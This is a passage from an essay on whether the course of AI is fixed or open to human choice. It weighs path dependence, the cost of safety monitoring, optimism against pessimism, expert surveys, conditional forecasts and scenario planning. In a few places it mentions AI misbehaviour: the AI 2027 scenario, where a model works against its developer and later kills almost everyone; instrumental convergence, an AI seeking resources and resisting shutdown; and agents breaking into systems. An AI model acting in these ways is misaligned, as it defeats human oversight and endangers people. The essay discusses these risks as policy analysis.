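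These commitments are strong evidence of momentum but weaker evidence that the outcome was inevitable. Much of the money followed the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not expected. If the boom began partly by accident and now makes a halt far more expensive, it is a case of path dependence, which suggests that people had more freedom to choose in 2022 than they have now. A determinist can reply that such a profitable technology would have attracted the money within a year or two anyway, and rivals did follow ChatGPT quickly, which supports that reply.

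Fast copying is also weaker evidence about the terms on which people use AI than about when they get it. Raschka's comparison would treat three developers as equal if they reached the same test score within three months of each other, even if one monitored its agents closely, another published its model's parameters and the third sold mainly to armies.

### How long the changes might last

Companies and governments repeatedly held back valuable systems in 2026, at some cost, and every case contradicts the claim that they cannot do so. But the delays lasted from eleven days to perhaps eight weeks, well short of the three-month gap between closed and open models, so they do not test the claim by Barnett and colleagues that people can delay such a technology but not forgo it.

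Safeguards have a better chance of lasting than delays, because a company can keep them while it goes on selling its products. OpenAI's monitoring is a useful case since it has a known price. If costs fall 13-fold a year and monitoring adds 20 per cent to the cost of a service, a company that pays for it is behind a careless rival by

log(1.2) / log(13) = 0.07 years

or about 26 days. The lag does not grow, because both companies benefit from the same falling costs. Customers might accept it for the sake of agents that don't break into other people's systems. The real burden could be lighter, as OpenAI's 20 per cent applies only to the work it monitors, or heavier if security checks slow down research. Still, a handicap of that size seems too small for competition to eliminate quickly, which leaves managers and regulators some room to insist on it.

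It is much less clear whether the long-run outcome depends on any of this. OpenAI's new rules are at most about four months old, and the companies have not yet reached the accord's first deadline. Neither the rules nor the accord has been through a change of management or president, or a rival's sudden lead. If MacAskill is right that AI could start to make outcomes permanent within a decade or two, it might be enough for good safeguards to last until then and influence how people build the systems that follow. But a few months of evidence cannot show that they will.

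The new safeguards may also fail Tarsney's fourth condition. Every major AI laboratory had reported cyber incidents by August, and most would have tightened their security in response, whatever OpenAI did. The pauses may have brought these improvements forward by a few weeks. They may also have made it easier for another company to stop training when something goes wrong, though no other leading developer has announced a pause so far.

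Publishing a model's parameters looks like the most lasting decision of all. Anthropic could withdraw its closed models on the day the letter came, but a developer loses control of parameters once it has published them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but no government can recall every copy. Even so, publication might change little in the long run if another developer would have published an equally capable model three months later. It would matter far more if the model could do serious and permanent harm in those three months, or if everyone else able to build one had been willing to wait.

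## Do optimism and pessimism tell anyone what to do?

Journalists often sort people who write about AI into optimists and pessimists. A common criticism is that neither outlook tells anyone what to do. A forecast gives the probability that things will turn out well, but a person choosing between two actions needs to know how much each would change that probability. A minister who learns that AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well still doesn't know whether to sign a treaty on AI, because the treaty could raise that chance by fifteen percentage points, lower it by ten or leave it unchanged.

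She needs to know the treaty's influence, meaning how much it would change the expected value of the future. Someone could know that expected value exactly and still have no idea how much the treaty would change it.

### Prophecy and advice

In *All Life is Problem Solving*, the philosopher Karl Popper (2001) called himself "an optimist who has no knowledge of the future". In a 1991 lecture reprinted there, he argued that people can judge the present but can only influence the future, so they should ask what would make the world a little better rather than what will happen. His better-known remark that optimism is a duty (quoted in Quote Differ's *David Deutsch misquotes Karl Popper’s The Myth of the Framework*) meant that everyone shares responsibility for what comes next, not that things will probably go well.

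Popper had a personal reason to distrust forecasts. In the winter of 1918–19, aged sixteen, he accepted Marx's argument that socialism was bound to come. He took this to mean that resisting socialism was criminal and that he had a duty to help it along, even when he saw communists lie. After police shot some of his young comrades at a demonstration, he asked himself whether he had ever tested the argument, and he gave up Marxism before he turned seventeen.

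So he had drawn a conclusion about what to do from a forecast, and he decided that the conclusion was wrong. If an outcome is certain, working towards it changes only when and how it happens, and its certainty is no reason to think that sooner is better. The same applies to full automation. Barnett and his colleagues have reason to hasten it only because they also think it is desirable.

In the lecture Popper went further and rejected any attempt to infer the future from present trends. That is too strong, because nobody can choose between two policies without predicting something about each. He had made a better distinction in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where he separated forecasts, such as a warning that a typhoon is coming, from predictions about what an action would achieve, such as the advice that a shelter will survive a typhoon only if it has buttresses on the north side.

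The economist Paul Romer, in *Conditional Optimism*, makes much the same distinction with two children. A child waiting for presents shows what he calls complacent optimism, while a child who thinks she could build a treehouse with some wood, some nails and a few friends shows conditional optimism. Romer applies this to natural resources. Over two centuries people came to extract a hundred or a thousand times as much each year, yet prices showed no long-run tendency to rise. This progress happened because inventors kept finding cheaper ways to extract resources, although it looked effortless. The same ingenuity now makes fossil fuels too cheap, so he proposes a tax on greenhouse gases that starts low and rises on a fixed schedule, giving inventors a reason to find ways to avoid it before it becomes painful.

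Romer's optimism is more useful than the first child's because it is conditional on the tax. But a decision about the tax also depends on what would happen without it, and Romer can recommend it only because he thinks that outcome would be much worse.

In *Why I'm a proud solutionist*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, accepts that optimism or pessimism can be rational on a specific question but considers both too vague to be a general outlook. His example is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that Britain was in danger of running out of food. The population was growing, farmland was limited, and the Chilean salts and Peruvian guano that supplied nitrogen fertiliser were being used up. Crookes also called on chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber did this in the laboratory about ten years later, and German factories were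 producing the fertiliser on a large scale by the First World War. Crookes's forecast was gloomy, but his advice was excellent because he had identified the one shortage that chemists could do something about. In a summary on his blog, The Roots of Progress, Crawford recommends being "neither optimists nor pessimists, but solutionists".

The technology researcher danah boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, uses "solutionism" to mean almost the opposite, a faith in some technology so strong that its holders can't hear criticism of it. She and Crawford still agree on a lot. She complains that both enthusiasts and critics of AI reason as if one step made one result inevitable, but she also rejects the idea that any future is possible. In her view, a new technology makes some futures easier to reach and others harder, as chemotherapy does for a patient. A good doctor picks a treatment,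 watches how the patient responds and adjusts. boyd was surprised by how few people were setting up ways to observe AI's effects on the industries it was supposed to transform.

She does find some use for overconfidence. Studies of NASA teams found that scientists planned missions as though success were assured, which helped them work together through years of uncertain funding. But tight budgets and political supervision also limited NASA's ambitions, and boyd thinks the AI companies face fewer such limits.

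Recent writers on AI share this criticism, but their worry is more practical. In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) report strong dislike of AI among researchers in fields from cybersecurity to public health, and fear that the people best placed to steer the technology will dismiss it as a "lost cause" and leave the steering to others. Altman has said that technology happens because it is possible. Garrison Lovely replied in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025) that technology happens because people make it happen. An essay from the Hoover Institution lists Lovely among the opposing "prophets" of AI and concludes, much as he did, that people are "still driving the story".

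### Official reports on choice

The claim that people can still choose has become almost an official position. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an international group of experts concluded that nothing about the future of general-purpose AI is inevitable. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) ended with the sentence "AI does not happen to us; choices made by people determine its future". In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write a little more cautiously that the trajectory of AI "is not fixed" and that choices over the coming years will shape it.

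People with very different forecasts worked on the 2026 edition. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to behave much like earlier technologies. Contributors disagreed about how severe the risks may become and whether present safeguards are adequate. The report does not necessarily represent every contributor's view, but their work on a report that concludes the outcome depends on people's choices suggests that whether the outcome is still open is a separate question from whether to be optimistic about it.

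These statements are weak evidence that the future is open. None comes with an estimate of how much any decision would change the outcome. Bengio and colleagues mainly document uncertainty, and some of it concerns questions that don't depend on anyone's decisions, such as whether current training methods will reach a technical limit. They also decline to recommend policies, because governments asked them for a summary of the science. They do describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that don't work if they act early but may leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

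Some officials give conditional warnings instead. The United Nations quotes Maria Ressa, who co-chairs its scientific panel on AI, as warning that humanity will miss the promised gains "if the world keeps moving along this trajectory". According to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN guide to the panel's work, the panel believes that AI's impact will depend on choices made today. Ressa's warning clearly expresses default pessimism, but a government that agreed with it would still have to find out which change of course would do better.

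### How far a push moves the odds

Forecasts and influence might be connected all the same. Imagine that everything favouring a good outcome adds up to a single score x, and that the probability of a good outcome follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and 0.0475 when p is 5 or 95 per cent. The same small push therefore changes the probability about five times as much at 50 per cent as at 5 or 95 per cent. If the world works this way, a very confident forecast, whether optimistic or pessimistic, implies that small efforts achieve little, and people who think the odds are even have the most reason to act.

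The pattern is different for large pushes. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, from a small push and a large one. The small push adds 0.1 to the score. The large push is big enough to raise the chance of survival from 10 to 60 per cent, as a successful worldwide ban does in the earlier example about MIRI.

| Starting probability | Small push | Large push |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 37 |
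| 10% | 0.9 | 50 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 43 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 5 |

So a pessimist who thinks a ban is achievable may have more to gain from acting than someone who thinks the odds are even.

The curve is an assumption, and no data on AI support it. It implies that a given effort multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start. (Yudkowsky's measure of "dignity" likewise counts each doubling of the odds as equal progress.) Real efforts may not work that way. A treaty might achieve nothing until the last major country joins and a great deal afterwards, and if so, the steep part of the curve could lie anywhere. The outcome may also be settled already, with the 50 per cent reflecting only our ignorance of it, in which case we have no influence.

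If the chance of a good outcome is now p, no action can raise it by more than 1 − p or lower it by more than p. A forecast therefore sets an upper limit on how much any action could help, but it doesn't show which actions would help or whether any would.

### When a probability is enough to decide

Optimists and pessimists have a good reply to the criticism. People use probabilities to choose between actions all the time. A 90 per cent chance of rain gives a walker reason to take an umbrella, even though the umbrella has no effect on the rain. She already knows how useful an umbrella is in wet weather and in dry, so she needs only the forecast to decide.

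The same can hold for AI. Suppose that going ahead succeeds 95 per cent of the time if alignment is easy and 10 per cent of the time if it is hard. Halting development gives up some benefits but is safe, and yields 70 per cent of the full value in both cases. If q is the probability that alignment is easy, the expected values are

going ahead: 0.95q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.10 + 0.85q

halting: 0.70

Going ahead is better only if q is above 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71 per cent. An optimist who puts q at 90 per cent expects 0.865 from going ahead and should favour it. A pessimist who puts q at 20 per cent expects 0.27 and should favour a halt. They agree about what each policy would achieve in each case and differ only in their estimates of q.

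Optimists and pessimists both act on their beliefs. Optimists start companies and campaign against regulation that would slow them down, and pessimists campaign for a halt.

But the reply works because the example specifies the value of a halt. If a halt would collapse and leave the least careful developers in front, and so preserve only 50 per cent of the value, going ahead would be better whenever q was above 47 per cent. If a halt would preserve 90 per cent of the value, q would have to be above 94 per cent. An optimist and a pessimist who both put q at 60 per cent could therefore want opposite policies because they disagree about whether a treaty would hold.

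People with similar fears have reached opposite conclusions. MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence. Anthropic's founders also thought AI might be catastrophic, but they expected others to build it anyway and concluded that a company worried about safety should be among the leaders. The two groups disagree mainly about what a halt or one company's abstention would achieve, and neither can settle that by better estimating how likely catastrophe is.

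The criticism therefore applies to optimism and pessimism as general attitudes, but not to probabilities. An estimate of how hard alignment is can settle which policy to choose, once someone has worked out what each policy would do if alignment is easy and if it is hard. An estimate of how AI will turn out overall is less useful, because it already includes a guess about which policies people will adopt.

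### What experts expect

Most surveys of experts ask for that kind of overall estimate. Schneier and Sanders cite two on AI's general effects, one by the Pew Research Center and one by Arizona State University. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked a much larger group about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 that compared specialists with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together people it chose because they disagreed.

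| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | About 1,000 AI experts in the United States | AI's effect on the country over 20 years | 56% expected it to be positive |
| Arizona State, 2023 | 232 scientists in many fields | Feelings about generative AI in daily life | Concern outweighed excitement by nearly three to one |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors of papers at leading AI venues | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
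| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists and superforecasters | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Medians of 3% and 0.38% |
| *Roots of Disagreement* | 22 people, some concerned and some sceptical | Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Medians of 20% and 0.12% |

Small changes in wording affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked another group how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10 per cent, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen and so can't be more likely. Individual answers also varied widely. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least a one in ten chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

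The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" fit the survey answers poorly. About 68 per cent of Grace's respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. A researcher could therefore call herself an optimist and still think AI more dangerous than any other technology. Similarly, most of the pessimists put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 5 per cent or more.

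All these surveys predate the AI systems of 2026, and many respondents may have changed their minds. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that some had not thought much about the subject. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea, central to MIRI's case, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek resources and resist being switched off. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

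Disagreement among experts is good evidence that nobody knows the answer, but it isn't evidence that the outcome depends on what people do. If half the members of a panel are certain that disaster will come and half are certain that it won't, whatever anyone does, the average forecast is 50 per cent, yet no member thinks the future is open. The members of another panel might all put the risk at 5 per cent, but only because they expect governments to spend heavily on safety, and they would all say 30 per cent otherwise. They agree with one another and think that a great deal depends on present action.

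A survey could measure how open people think the outcome is by asking each person for two numbers, the risk if governments adopt some policy and the risk if they don't. Grace and colleagues came closer to this when they asked how much priority society should give to research on AI safety. About 70 per cent of respondents wanted it to get more priority than it had, a larger majority than one would expect from the median estimate of the risk. Even a person who thinks disaster unlikely may think more research is worth its modest cost.

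### Whether hope or fear makes people act

A forecast can also change the outcome by changing what people do. Schneier and Sanders worry that gloom will keep scientists from trying. Romer thinks pessimism is "more likely to foster denial, procrastination, apathy, anger, and recrimination", though he cites no experiments. Psychologists have run many such experiments, mostly about health and the climate.

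Frightening messages work to some extent. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies of more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction, and found no circumstances in which they backfired. The effect was about twice as large when the message also explained what people could do about the danger and assured them that doing it would help.

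Good news can also make people less motivated to act. In a study by Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016), people who read that the world was making progress in cutting carbon emissions felt less threatened and less motivated to help than people who read a gloomier message. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern when they surveyed Americans about the reasons for their hopes and doubts. People who were hopeful because they thought humanity could act were more likely to support climate policies. People who trusted God or nature to solve the problem, or who thought it was too late, were less likely to. The survey can't show whether hope led to support, because campaigning may also make people hopeful.

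The largest experiment is a reason not to rely on any message. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven kinds of message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Messages of doom increased the sharing of climate information the most, by about 12 per cent. None of the eleven got people to do more of a dull task that paid for planting real trees, and several got them to do less.

Experiments on AI are rarer. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but did not make them care less about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. However, Hoes and Gilardi measured worry rather than action, and they did not test a message that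 disaster is unavoidable.

The results fit Romer's distinction better than his dismissal of pessimism. Fear seems to help if people also believe that they can do something, and hope seems to help unless it is a belief that others will act. But an engineer deciding whether to take a job in AI safety is not much like a smoker reading a leaflet, so the results may not apply there. And if nothing would help, a message that made people more active would only waste their time.

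### Forecasts with an "if"

Conditional forecasts are the most direct answer to the criticism. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20 per cent chance and superforecasters 8 per cent. The forecasters raised their estimate to 18 per cent when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. A government could use this result to plan to start preparing for very fast progress once AI systems reach that level.

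The supposition concerns an event, though, not a policy, and a forecast that is conditional on a policy can badly mislead. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a treaty reduces the risk of disaster in both cases, from 4 to 2 per cent if it is easy and from 60 to 40 per cent if it is hard. Governments are more likely to sign when they see alarming incidents, so they sign 80 per cent of the time in the hard case and 20 per cent in the easy one. The forecasts are then

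risk if governments sign: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 2% = 32%

risk if they don't: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 4% = 15%

A careful forecaster would report that disaster is twice as likely with a treaty as without, although the treaty makes everyone safer. Similarly, people who have recently called an ambulance are more likely to die than people who haven't. The governments need to know how signing would change the risk if everything else stayed the same. It would fall from 32 per cent to 21, but a forecaster can estimate that effect only by thinking about how the treaty works.

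Conditional questions can also show where people disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement*, the institute asked its two groups to find events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly twenty. But when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40. Much of the apparent disagreement between optimists and pessimists was about how soon and how things might go wrong.

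### Scenarios with more than one ending

Some forecasters write their forecasts as stories. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, follows a fictional American company month by month until it finds evidence that its best model is working against it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps going to stay ahead of China, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down, goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small group of people.

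The split makes the story more useful than an ordinary prediction because both endings start from the same world, so the difference between them is, in the authors' judgment, the effect of a single decision. They did not present the second ending as a recommendation, and it leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

Adding detail to a story makes it more persuasive but less likely to come true. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations within a year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A reader who finds *AI 2027* gripping may likewise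 overestimate how likely each of its two endings is.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, published a more hopeful pair of scenarios in AI Pathways, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In one, developers concentrate on powerful tools that assist people and do not act on their own. In the other, called d/acc, many independent groups build defensive technologies and better ways to cooperate. Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts and listed what each path would require. The forecasting site Metaculus opened questions on milestones for each path, so that people could see whether the world was moving towards either.

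According to a reader who quoted the study, nearly every expert interviewed for the first scenario, the tool path, preferred it, at least for the near term. This surprised him because only one person in 39 had supported a ban on AI agents in his own survey of an online forum. A project member replied that people see the tool path as a way to keep their options open, not as a permanent rule. The path has since become harder to take because companies now sell agents widely and would have to withdraw products that customers depend on.

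Other scenarios differ in things that nobody chooses. For the 2026 safety report, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described four ways that AI could develop by 2030. Progress might stall, as it did in the speed of airliners after 1960, or slow down, as it did in the discovery of antibiotics. It might continue steadily, as it did in computer chips for fifty years, or accelerate, as it did in DNA sequencing. A government can check whether its plans would work in all four scenarios.

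Such a set needs frequent revision. In the OECD's scenario where progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours. But Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 the best models could already complete software tasks of up to 2.5 hours with a 50% success rate, and that this length was doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would pass 24 hours within two years, so a plan that assumes progress will stop at the level in the OECD's scenario could be out of date long before 2030.

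### Plans for easy and hard cases

Anthropic organised its early strategy around three cases for how hard alignment might be, which it described in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). If alignment was easy, the main dangers would be misuse and social disruption. If it was of intermediate difficulty, a good outcome was possible but would take a lot of scientific work. If it was practically unsolvable, Anthropic thought its job would be to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that the world could stop dangerous systems from being built. It planned a mix of research useful in different cases and wanted to find out how hard alignment actually was.

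The earlier example shows why a mixed plan can be attractive. Suppose the example also had a third option, building slowly with heavy testing, that achieves 85 per cent of the full value if alignment is easy and 60 per cent if it is hard.

| Chance that alignment is easy | Go ahead | Build slowly | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27 | 65 | 70 |
| 50% | 53 | 73 | 70 |
| 90% | 87 | 83 | 70 |

Building slowly is the best choice whenever the chance is between 40 and 83 per cent, and many self-described optimists and pessimists give estimates in that range. Building slowly is also never far behind the best option in the table, so a government that chooses it does not lose much if its estimate is wrong.

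Finding out which case is real could be worth even more. Someone who puts the chance that alignment is easy at exactly the threshold of 71 per cent, and who can only go ahead or halt, can expect 70 points from either choice. With a perfect test of whether alignment is easy, she would go ahead only if it was, and could expect about 88. The test would add 6 points for the confident optimist at 90 per cent and 5 for the pessimist at 20 per cent. No such test exists. The calculation also leaves out a weakness in Anthropic's plan, which required a company that earns its money from powerful AI to be willing to announce that nobody should build it.

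Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor doubt that compromise always works. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change the economy over decades because organisations adapt slowly even when invention is fast. They think some policies designed for superintelligence would do harm in that world. For example, if governments confined powerful AI to a few trusted companies, they would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. In the terms of the table, a compromise can be worse than both of the policies it combines.

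They recommend resilience instead, which means making society better able to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. Governments could protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and help defenders use AI. Many of these measures would be worth having even if the authors are wrong about how normal AI is. They also want governments to reduce uncertainty by paying for research on how people use AI and what goes wrong.

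Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI. Weak points also affect one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Companies that pay for resilience get only part of the benefit, so they tend to spend too little on it. Tools that find software flaws also help attackers as well as defenders.

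Resilience also requires that some people survive to recover. It suits a world in which AI causes a series of damaging but limited accidents, which is roughly what most optimists and many pessimists expect. MIRI expects the first serious failure to leave no survivors, in which case better hospitals and incident reports would do little good. A government that gives MIRI's forecast even a 5 per cent chance has a reason to spend something on preventing that failure as well, and to find out whether the spending would make it less likely.
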